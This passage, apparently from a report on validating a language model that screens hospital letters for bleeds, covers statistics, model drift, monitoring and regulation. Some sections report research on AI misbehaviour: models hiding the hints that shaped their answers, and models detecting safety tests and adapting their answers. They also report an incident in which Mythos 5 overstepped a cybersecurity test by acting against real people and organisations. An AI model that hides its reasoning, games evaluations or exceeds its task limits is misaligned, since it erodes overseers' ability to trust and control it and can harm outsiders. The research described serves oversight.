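The guarantee doesn't hold for each group of letters either. Suppose 5% of the bleeds appear in scanned letters, and coverage is 57% for those and 97% for the rest. Overall coverage is still 95% (0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57%), but the system drops "bleed" for 43% of the bleeds in scanned letters. The team could calibrate the scanned letters separately, but would need another 199 bleeds from scanned letters for the same precision.

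The guarantee also does not apply to an individual letter. The method may be far more likely than average to exclude the right answer when a letter is vague. With a limited sample, no method can guarantee coverage for every possible letter unless it makes further assumptions or keeps nearly every answer.

Coverage also does not measure how useful the sets are. If the model assigned probabilities at random, the threshold would keep "bleed" for about 95% of all letters, and nurses would have to read almost everything. Repeated errors can leave them with nearly as much to read. Suppose 12 of the 199 calibration bleeds get a probability of 1%, the lowest the model ever gives. The 190th smallest score is then 0.99, so every letter with a probability of 1% keeps "bleed". Those letters may be most of the study, in which case the model saves hardly any work even though the coverage guarantee still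 holds.

### Longer answers

A set of possible answers is impractical for free text such as summaries, because a model could write too many different ones to list. Researchers have instead adapted conformal prediction to remove doubtful claims from an answer.

Suppose the team wants a short account of each bleed. A program splits the account into claims and gives each a confidence score, such as the share of repeated accounts that support it. Clinicians check the claims in 199 calibration accounts. For each account, they record the highest score among its false claims, or zero if it has none. The team uses the 190th smallest of these 199 scores as the threshold. In each new account, the program deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold. By the same argument as before, at least 95% of new accounts will then contain no false claims, on average.

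The cost is lost content. Imagine a threshold of 0.85 and an account with these claims:

| Claim | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient passed black stools | 0.98 | Kept |
| Haemoglobin fell from 11.0 to 9.6 | 0.95 | Kept |
| The patient received two units of blood | 0.80 | Deleted |
| Doctors stopped the blood thinner | 0.70 | Deleted |
| The source was a stomach ulcer | 0.55 | Deleted |

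The guarantee limits false claims but not omissions, so even an empty answer would satisfy it. Here the threshold leaves only two of the five claims, even if all five are true. One of the deleted claims is the transfusion, and without it this bleed would not count as major, because the haemoglobin fell by less than 2 grams per decilitre. If the model repeats the same false claims in every version of its account, the threshold can rise to 1 and delete everything.

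### What developers provide

Users often have to estimate this uncertainty themselves. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 general-purpose models, trained on satellite images and similar data, that scientists adapt for tasks such as mapping forests. The developers of 26 models had not released usable weights, so the reviewers did not rate those models' other features. None of the remaining 63 had a documented way to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, though 96.8% of them came with the code and data needed to reproduce their benchmark results.

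The review counted a project only if it supplied working code for the uncertainty of each prediction or pixel and mentioned it in its documentation. Some developers may have added such a feature since the review ended in January 2026. But the strict standard alone does not easily explain why none of the 63 projects met it.

It is also at odds with what some users want. Young and colleagues asked researchers at a conservation centre what would matter most for trusting a model's output in a publication or policy recommendation. Of the ten who answered, five chose a clear display of where the model is confident and where it is not, and three chose high benchmark accuracy. Ten people from one centre can't represent the field, but the preference for a confidence display is reasonable, because an ecologist can't use a benchmark average to decide which parts of a forest map to check on the ground.

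Scientists with field measurements could apply conformal prediction to such a model without the developer's help. They would need measurements from a random sample of the places on the map, but field teams tend to go where there are roads. A threshold set using accessible forest would not be guaranteed to hold for the remote interior. The letter team can avoid this problem because it can sample at random from all the letters in the study.

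## Does a model's stated reasoning or internal working add evidence?

A random sample supports conclusions about the letters in the study. A second hospital that wants to use the same model can't rely on that sample, because its doctors write differently. An engineer could argue that a hip implant simulation that includes every relevant input should work in both hospitals, because the same physical laws apply in both. The letter team might be able to make a similar argument if it knew how the model tells a new bleed from an old one.

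If the first hospital's template puts old illnesses under the heading "Past medical history", one model might rely on that heading and another on dates and verb tenses. Both could get the same score on the hospital's letters, however large the sample, but only the second would be likely to do well at a hospital without the template. The team could try to find out which kind of model it has by reading the model's written reasoning or examining its network.

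### Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Researchers call written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a way to test this by planting hints.

The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose. The hint may be the user's guess, a line of code that looks like part of the scoring program, or a black square beside the correct option in ten worked examples. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint, which probably caused the switch. They also correct for switches that would have happened by chance.

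Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to TechRepublic's *Which Two AI Models Are 'Unfaithful' at Least 25% of the Time*. Anthropic found that unfaithful reasoning was substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving the hint out to save space. Faithfulness was lower on harder questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that further training raised faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

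Similarly, if some of the letters start with a billing code for bleeding, the model might answer "yes" because of the code while its reasoning cites a fall in haemoglobin. Anyone who believed this reasoning would expect the model to do just as well on letters without codes.

Anthropic's reports on several later models said that hint tests no longer worked because the models had largely stopped using the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a study from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes this. All 30 models it tested, many of them from 2026, still followed wrong hints some of the time, though the newer Claude models did so less than the older ones. The study counted reasoning as faithful only if it mentioned the hint and depended on it to reach the answer, so mentioning the hint at the end to check an answer already reached did not count.

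All 30 models were more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the study's design. A correct hint can change the answer only if the model first got the question wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without using the hint. The median gap was 19 points after the study excluded every question that a model ever answered correctly unaided.

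This is mildly encouraging for a team that wants to catch errors, because misleading hints matter most to it. However, the GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. Their developer shows users only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

The rates also depend heavily on the grader. The study used a language model to judge whether each piece of reasoning was faithful, and an older judge found much less faithfulness than a newer one in the same text. DeepSeek-R1 scored close to its result in Anthropic's experiment with the older judge, but far higher with the newer one. The 2025 percentages are therefore rough, although models clearly do often omit something that changed their answer.

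Some researchers doubt that an omitted hint proves much. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to look for an argument for option A, and that argument might then produce the answer. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* objects that using a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that helps the model with long or complicated tasks. If the model can't do a task without the scratchpad, the scratchpad has to contain useful information.

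These are good reasons to read the reasoning of an agent that works for hours. They matter less for the letter team, because a model can probably detect a transfusion with little written reasoning. The number of tasks that require written reasoning may also be shrinking. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

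Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the text short, added mistakes or paraphrased it. If someone changes 9.4 to 11.9 in "haemoglobin fell from 12.1 to 9.4" and the model still answers "yes", its answer probably didn't depend on that step.

### Reasons that people can check

An explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful. Suppose the model justifies a "yes" by writing, "The patient vomited blood on 3 March and received two units." If a nurse finds this in the letter, the "yes" is right, even if the model actually relied on a billing code.

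Suppose the model writes, "I ignored the ulcer because it bled in 2019." The nurse can check the date, but not whether the date was the reason the model ignored the ulcer. That reason is a claim about the model, and confirming it would help the team predict what the model will do with other letters. A checked quotation supports only one answer, so it can't replace any of the 59 bleeds the team needs for its validation test.

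When the model answers "no", the team could ask it to list every mention of bleeding, anaemia or transfusion in the letter and give a reason for dismissing each one. A nurse could quickly spot a bad reason, but would have to read the letter to notice a mention the model left out.

The team can test whether billing codes affect the answers without relying on the model's own explanation. It deletes the codes from a few hundred letters, runs the model again and compares the answers. Researchers detect the influence of a hint in the same way. The test only works if the team thinks to check the billing codes.

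### What individual neurons do

*Interpretability* researchers look for such influences inside the network. Much of a language model consists of *neurons*, units that each calculate a number, called an *activation*, for each token the model processes. Each neuron then multiplies a fixed pattern by its activation and adds the result to the information passed to later layers.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence against studying neurons one at a time. For years, many researchers had thought this approach was hopeless because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. In one well-known case, a neuron in an image classifier became active for pictures of both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made preliminary checks of an open language model, Qwen3-32B,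 counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's estimate, because someone could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

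In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers working with Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron in a small Llama model that promotes the word "John" for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

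The number of neurons involved may be a bigger obstacle than their individual meanings. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) kept only the most active neurons for each token, about 8% of those in the parts of the network it tested, and prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. An explanation of one answer could therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is easy to understand.

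### Turning a mechanism into evidence

Suppose the letter team wants to know how the model recognises old bleeds. A researcher takes letters that mention an old bleed and that the model correctly marks "no", then looks for the neurons that push it towards that answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to do this. If some of the neurons seem to respond to the heading "Past medical history", the researcher switches them off. If the answers change to "yes", and switching off other neurons has no such effect, the model was relying on the heading in those letters.

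That explains a few answers, but to use it as evidence about a new hospital, the team would also need to know that the explanation leaves out nothing important. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* defines *completeness* as how accurately an explanation reflects what a network does, and reports that explanations based on single neurons fell short of it in AlexNet, an older image classifier. In the letter study, some neurons might become active only when a letter contains one ward's abbreviations. If the researcher traced no letters from that ward, the explanation would omit those neurons.

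The best test of an explanation is whether it predicts answers nobody has seen yet. The team could take 200 letters that mention an old bleed but record no new one, and delete the heading while leaving the dates in place. The right answer is still "no" for every letter. False alarms should rise sharply, perhaps from 6 to 90, if the model relies on the heading, and hardly change if it relies on the dates. A sharp rise would be a reason not to use the model at a hospital without the template. A small change would be some reason to expect it to work there, but the team would still have to test it on that hospital's letters, which may differ in other ways.

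Anyone can run this test without looking inside the model. But the idea of deleting the heading came from interpretability, and the team might never have thought of it because every letter in its sample had one. Providing ideas for tests may be the most practical use of interpretability research at present. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than programs trained on labelled examples. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to investigating and monitoring unwanted behaviour.

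A team that rents a commercial model can't do this tracing without the weights, and it would learn little about that model by tracing a different, open one.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results apply to actual use only if the model behaves the same way there as in testing. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests. They may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

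An AISI investigation shows how this can make results hard to interpret. In July 2026, during AISI's tests of cybersecurity skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then tested eight recent models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such behaviour was (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

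Anthropic's later models overstepped the limits of the task far less often than Mythos 5 did. But the idea that the exercise might be a test of their conduct also appeared in their reasoning much more often than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real and how much came from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

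Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model concludes that the people in a scenario are simulated, it may take actions it would not take against real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its behaviour in that test is weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. Asking a model what it would do does not replace a realistic test. Mythos 5 often took actions that it stated, when asked separately, would harm real people.

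Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to judge whether the models had recognised the test. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify such reasoning. A model that recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning would not appear in their counts.

The letter team can avoid the problem by changing the order of its work. It freezes the system, runs the model on all 100,000 letters and stores the answers. After that, a computer draws the random sample for clinicians to read. The model can't have treated the sampled letters differently, because nobody had chosen them when it answered. However, the team has to pay for a full run before it knows whether the model is good enough.

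This isn't an option when the model's mistakes could do harm before anyone checks them. If an agent can send emails or change files, evaluators have to test it first in a simulation realistic enough that the agent behaves as it would in use.

### Does opacity matter if the tests are good?

People who think it doesn't matter how a model works internally can point to medicine. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully understand how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Regulators approve drugs mainly because trials show that they work and are acceptably safe, without requiring a complete account of the mechanism. By this standard, researchers can use a model in the study if it passes a well-designed test on randomly chosen letters.

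Human experts are opaque too, and the letter team accepts its clinicians' verdicts without knowing what happens in their brains. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* compares language models to the brain, which neuroscientists are also far from understanding. And people's accounts of their own decisions may be no more faithful than a model's. *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* remarks that people's explanations for their actions are often rationalisations after the fact.

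On the other side, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, predicts that safety-critical industries such as nuclear power will need some form of explainability before they adopt language models widely. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it. A low average error rate would do little to help an investigator explain why one patient came to harm.

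The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because doctors usually know something about how a drug works and use that knowledge where they have no trials. For example, they know which liver enzymes break down the blood thinner warfarin, so if a new drug blocks one of those enzymes, they can expect a higher risk of bleeding before any patient has taken the two together. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model will handle an unfamiliar template. The comparison with experts is also weaker than it looks, because people have long experience of how tired or inexperienced doctors go wrong and much less experience of how models do. A hundred thousand letters would also normally involve many doctors with different blind spots, whereas a single model can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

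The lack of an explanation matters less when the model's users can sample the conditions they care about. The second hospital can make up for it by having clinicians read a random selection of its own letters, which takes a few hundred hours. Power grid operators, however, may have to predict what would happen if they shut down a line they have never shut down before. The National Academies warn that accurate predictions of past data are not enough for such decisions, because a model must also get the effects of interventions right. Operators can test some interventions in simulators, but for the rest they need a reason to trust the model where they have no results. At present, neither the model's written reasoning nor research on its neurons can provide one.

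## How long does the evidence hold after the model, its users or the questions change?

Suppose regulators find the bleeding rate useful and ask for a new figure every month. The hospitals send 10,000 new letters a month, and the team runs them through the system it tested on letters from 2025. The test result applies to the 2025 letters and to the system as it was when tested. If the supplier alters the model or a hospital changes its template, the miss rate could rise without any visible sign in the answers.

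### When the supplier changes the model

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured a change of this kind in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*. They had GPT-4 read transcripts of follow-up calls to patients with suspected heart disease and answer questions such as whether the patient had died or gone into hospital. On three dates, they ran different versions of GPT-4 on one hospital's calls.

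| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with human reviewers | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| True "yes" answers missed | 3.9% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| False "yes" answers | 9.2% | 19.2% | 2.5% |

Overall agreement hardly changed between the first date and the last, but the share of missed "yes" answers more than doubled. A team that tracked only overall agreement would not have noticed the increase.

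Newer versions of a model are often worse at something. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores rose or fell by 8 percentage points on average, and 19 of the 40 changes were declines. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions, as Zhang (2026) recounts in *Same Name, Moving Target*.

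Asking for a fixed, dated version should prevent such surprises, but perhaps not all of them. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had a dated version of GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in a start-up whose founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them with identical prompts a year later. The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Taken together, the nine effects measured changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect did under the strictest test.

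The cause of the shifts is unknown, and the subject of the experiment is very different from discharge letters. Ordinary variation between runs might account for some of the smaller shifts. It is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, because Facchini repeated the experiment five weeks after the second round and found no detectable difference from that round.

A difference between a model's answers on two dates is hard to interpret on its own. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged about one radiograph in ten differently after a month. The supplier may have changed something, or the model may vary that much from one run to the next. The letter team should therefore run some letters twice on the same day to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

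### When someone edits the prompt or the software

Changes made by the team's own staff can also invalidate the assessment. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep its messages short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

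In March, Anthropic also released a change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later step, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

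The letter team can't use a 3% drop on a programming test to estimate how many bleeds the model would miss. But the company had far more testing capacity than a hospital team, and it still missed both problems in its tests. So if someone adds "answer briefly" to the letter team's prompt, the team can't assume the miss rate will stay the same.

### New letters, new users and new questions

The conditions of use can change even if the system doesn't. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using real messages that people had sent to OpenAI's models. They trained small language models on messages from one period, region or group of users, and tested them on messages from another. GPT-4o judged each model's responses against those of a model whose training data included the new period, region or group.

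On messages from a later period, one model trained on early messages gave a worse answer than a better-matched model in 53% of comparisons and tied in 15%. When the users were new, the models lost 88% of such comparisons on average. These figures don't measure how often the answers were wrong. The models had at most 14 billion weights, and a leading model trained on much broader data would probably be affected less.

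In the letter study, new inputs might come from a newly joined hospital or a new records system. The users who matter most are the nurses who reread the flagged letters. A less experienced group of nurses might accept more of the model's false alarms, as the inexperienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment. The original test of nurses and model together would not describe this new group.

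The questions can also change. A colleague who trusts the system might use it to count minor bleeds, or to ask whether the drug caused each bleed. The software would still return answers, but the team would have no evidence of their accuracy. The Finnish study of hospital records showed how much accuracy can differ between questions.

### Widening the use step by step

Aldieri and colleagues advise starting with a narrow use and widening it with new test sets. The letter team can do this by first approving the system only for the four hospitals the team sampled. When a fifth hospital joins, clinicians read a random sample of its letters, and the team adds the hospital only if the model passes.

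An input check can catch unfamiliar cases that arrive in the meantime. It compares each new case with the cases used for training and testing, and either blocks the answer or warns the user if the case doesn't seem to belong. The main drawback is that it needs extra data. In an example from Aldieri and colleagues, a predictor uses only 5 of the 20 quantities that doctors could observe. The check needs all 20 for every patient in the training and test sets, because a new patient may be unusual in one of the 15 that the predictor doesn't use.

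The team could record the hospital, ward, template and length of each tested letter. It could also convert each letter into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measure how far a new letter is from the nearest tested ones. Sending the most distant 1% to a nurse would add 100 letters a month. The team would have to keep the tested letters or their embeddings for as long as it used the check, and the hospitals might object on privacy grounds. The team also can't compare new letters with the supplier's training data, which it has never seen.

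Defining "unfamiliar" is the harder problem. Seegmiller and Preum point out that text has no explicit list of features and no known distribution to compare it with, so any measure of difference is a proxy. One of their measures compares whole collections of text, with lower scores meaning larger differences. It averaged 0.54 for messages from different periods and 0.05 for messages from different regions. The team could use a score like this to detect that a new hospital's letters are different overall, but not to identify which letters the model will misread.

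A check on individual letters can also flag a letter the model would read correctly, or pass one it would misread. A letter with a new logo and an unusual layout may look unfamiliar but still be easy to read. Another may look ordinary but contain a new abbreviation for a transfusion, which the model may misread. The check is still useful for spotting a new template or a scanned page.

### Trying a new version without relying on it

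The National Academies recommend that operators test systems for fusion reactors and power grids in three stages before anyone relies on them: first in a simulator, then on the real control hardware, and finally in shadow mode, where the systems receive live data but operators don't act on their answers. Full use depends on passing the first two stages.

Shadow mode takes little work for the letter team. When the supplier offers a new version, the team runs it on last month's letters, for which it has stored the old version's answers. Clinicians then read only the letters on which the two versions disagree. If both versions miss a bleed, that miss adds equally to both totals, so the team can calculate the difference between the totals from the disagreements alone.

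Suppose the versions disagree on 300 of the 10,000 letters. The clinicians find 70 bleeds that only the old version reported and 20 that only the new one reported, so the new version missed 50 more bleeds than the old one. If the old version missed 50 of the month's 1,000 bleeds, the miss rate has doubled from 5% to 10%. Reviewing the 300 letters takes one clinician about 25 hours, at five minutes a letter. The comparison gives only the difference between the versions, so the team still needs a separate estimate of the old version's miss rate.

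### Deciding in advance when to test again

*Requalification* means repeating part or all of the assessment after something changes. For high-consequence systems, the National Academies would require it after any change to the data, the model, the controller or the range of operating conditions. Deciding in advance which changes require requalification prevents a team under pressure from dismissing one as too small to matter.

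The strict version of this rule would be difficult to follow with a rented model. According to Facchini, OpenAI's documentation states that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the output of the same model. If each change required another 1,530 letters and 255 hours of reading, the team might spend more time on testing than it saved by using the model. A graded plan would be more realistic:

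| Trigger | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the prompt or the software | Rerun the letters that clinicians have already labelled |
| The supplier announces a new version | Rerun the labelled letters, then use shadow mode |
| A hospital joins or changes its records system | Read a new random sample from that hospital |
| New nurses take over the rereading | Test the nurses and the model together |
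| Someone wants to ask a different question | Start a new assessment |
| Monthly rereading finds too many missed bleeds | Stop reporting the rate and look for the cause |

Rerunning the labelled letters takes none of the clinicians' time and is a powerful test. If the team used the largest of its validation tests, it has 153 letters that record a bleed, and the model may miss at most three. A new version that missed 10% of such bleeds would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. But the letters gradually become less useful as a test if the team keeps adjusting the prompt until the system passes. They also can't show whether the letters hospitals write have since changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes building tests like this into the software, so that it automatically blocks any failing update until someone reviews it.

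US medical device makers can agree on such arrangements with the FDA through a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes as planned without a new application. For example, the maker might plan to retrain an image classifier on pictures from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds 95% of tumours.

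This works best for changes the maker controls. A company that builds a device on a rented language model can plan how to test the next version, but it can't schedule a test for a change that nobody announces. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a similar gap in the FDA's quality rules. After release, the rules require verification when a design changes, but generative AI may drift without any distinct modification. An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 suggests repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and monitoring for declining performance. These are part of a possible trade in which the agency would accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

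### How many letters must clinicians reread each month?

The letter team wants to notice if the share of missed bleeds doubles from 5% to 10%, whatever the cause. In every 1,000 letters, 5 of the 815 "no" letters (0.61%) record a bleed at a 5% miss rate, and 10 of 820 (1.22%) would at a 10% miss rate. Clinicians therefore need to read enough randomly chosen "no" letters to tell 0.61% from 1.22%.

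With 100 letters, the team would expect about 0.6 missed bleeds in a normal month and 1.2 after the doubling, which is too few to tell the difference. With 1,500 letters, it would expect about 9 and 18, so it can set an alarm level between them. If it raises the alarm at 15 or more missed bleeds, the binomial distribution gives about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal month and an 81% chance of noticing the doubling in the first month. The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes, with each alarm level set to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

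| "No" letters reread each month | Missed bleeds expected at 5% | Missed bleeds expected at 10% | Alarm level | Chance of noticing in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 67% |
| 1,500 | 9 | 18 | 15 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 24 | 19 | 89% |

Reading 1,500 letters takes one clinician 125 hours, or 250 hours in total if two clinicians each read every letter. The team would be repeating roughly the work of its largest validation test every month. It could instead read 500 letters a month and combine the results from the last three months, but it might then take three months to detect the change reliably. In that time the model would miss about 150 more bleeds than it would have without the change.

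If bleeds are rarer, the team needs more letters. In *Detection of Antithrombotic-Related Bleeding in Older Inpatients*, automated rules flagged a major bleed in 8.26% of 36,039 hospital stays. That rate is unconfirmed, but if 8.26% of the team's letters recorded a bleed, clinicians would have to read about 1,850 "no" letters to match the 81%.

As in the validation test, the sample must include letters that contain no word for bleeding. Draper and colleagues saved a great deal of reading by assuming that a patient had no bleeds in any month when their records contained no bleeding term, but monthly monitoring can't rely on that assumption.

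The nurses' rereading of the flagged letters can't replace this sample, because they never see the bleeds the model missed. They would confirm about 950 bleeds a month at first, and about 900 after the model's misses doubled. Someone might notice the fall, but the number would also drop to 900 if the model worked as well as before and the true bleeding rate fell from 10% to about 9.5%. Such changes do happen. In the Swiss research that produced the 8.26% figure, the rate of major bleeds was lower at Lausanne in 2021–2022 than in earlier data. A team that relied on flagged letters could therefore conclude that the drug had become safer when the model was actually missing more bleeds.

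### Who can detect a change in a rented model?

The supplier knows when it changes something, but may not have to tell anyone. Facchini examined the public documents of six language model providers and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. The notice periods in their documentation ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice before withdrawing a model for which their general policy was six months. OpenAI's policy does allow a shorter period for safety or legal reasons. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor. It disclosed this in its list of changes but not in the responses.

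Outsiders can detect some changes to a model from its output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 online model services and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so they compared each day's averages with the next day's and looked for unusually large jumps. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 services.

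The researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside those companies knows how many of the suspicions were right. The method costs about 14 cents a year per model, but only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that uses only the text of the replies. This method searches for inputs on which a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output, then sends them repeatedly.

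The letter team would know from either method's alarm that something had changed, but not whether the model now missed more bleeds. The team could check by running its labelled letters through the model again. Neither the supplier nor an outside monitor can do this for the team, because they don't have access to those letters.

The team can avoid unannounced model changes by running an open model on its own computers. Shi and colleagues did this with a small model that they trained further on telephone calls from the same trial. It agreed with the human reviewers on 94.7% of answers at the hospital where GPT-4 never exceeded 87.5%. Clinicians would still have to reread some of the "no" letters every month, because the way doctors write could change.

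## Should a general-purpose model be assessed for competence, as clinicians are, instead of for one use?

The letter team's evidence covers one question. If the hospitals also wanted the model to summarise scans, check doses and answer patients' messages, they would need a new assessment for each. At 255 hours of clinicians' reading per use, fifty uses would take 12,750 hours, or more than six years of one clinician's full-time work. Nobody could list all the uses of a model that talks to patients, because patients may ask it anything.

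Doctors pass general exams, work under supervision until they show they can manage alone, and are checked again during their careers. A newly qualified doctor doesn't take separate tests for reading discharge letters, assessing chest pain and adjusting insulin. Several researchers want to assess medical AI in a similar way.

### The case for certifying a model

Bakul Patel, who works on digital health regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard argued in a medical journal in 2026 that generative AI tools should be assessed as doctors are. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) summarises their argument. They reason that no assessment before release can cover every possible interaction with a tool or everything it will do afterwards. The same is true of doctors, and society already has a way to deal with that. Patel and Blumenthal would therefore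 have AI tools take certification exams, practise under expert clinicians as trainee doctors do, and go through retraining and recertification.

The FDA or a new national board could run this system, with the power to certify a tool and to withdraw the certificate. Patel and Blumenthal don't propose copying physician certification exactly, and they expect their scheme to need a lot of research first. Google would benefit from a certificate that covered many uses, so Patel has an interest in the outcome.

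Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in 2025 that regulators license medical AI much as they license physicians and nurse practitioners. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* gives two of their reasons. Current rules for medical software are written for products with a narrow labelled use, such as "classifies lung lesions", which doesn't suit a model that can read scans, dose drugs and counsel patients. The rules are also written for a single manufacturer, but Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* points out that one company may build a model, another may adapt it, and others may add plug-ins. A licence would not by itself determine which of them is liable for a mistake.

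Patel and Blumenthal are right that nobody can test every interaction, but that alone doesn't rule out testing for each use. The letter team doesn't test every letter either. It tests a random sample, which supports a conclusion about the rest. The harder problem is finding a population to sample. The letters already exist, but an assistant for patients has no conversations until people start using it.

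### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a competency-based approach to medical devices that use generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. It proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Guidance may be years away. The main guidance documents on AI devices came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper and 2021 action plan, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

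The FDA would require each manufacturer to evaluate its own finished device, as people would use it, instead of certifying the foundation model. This differs greatly from a general licence, because two companies that built devices on the same model would each need their own evidence.

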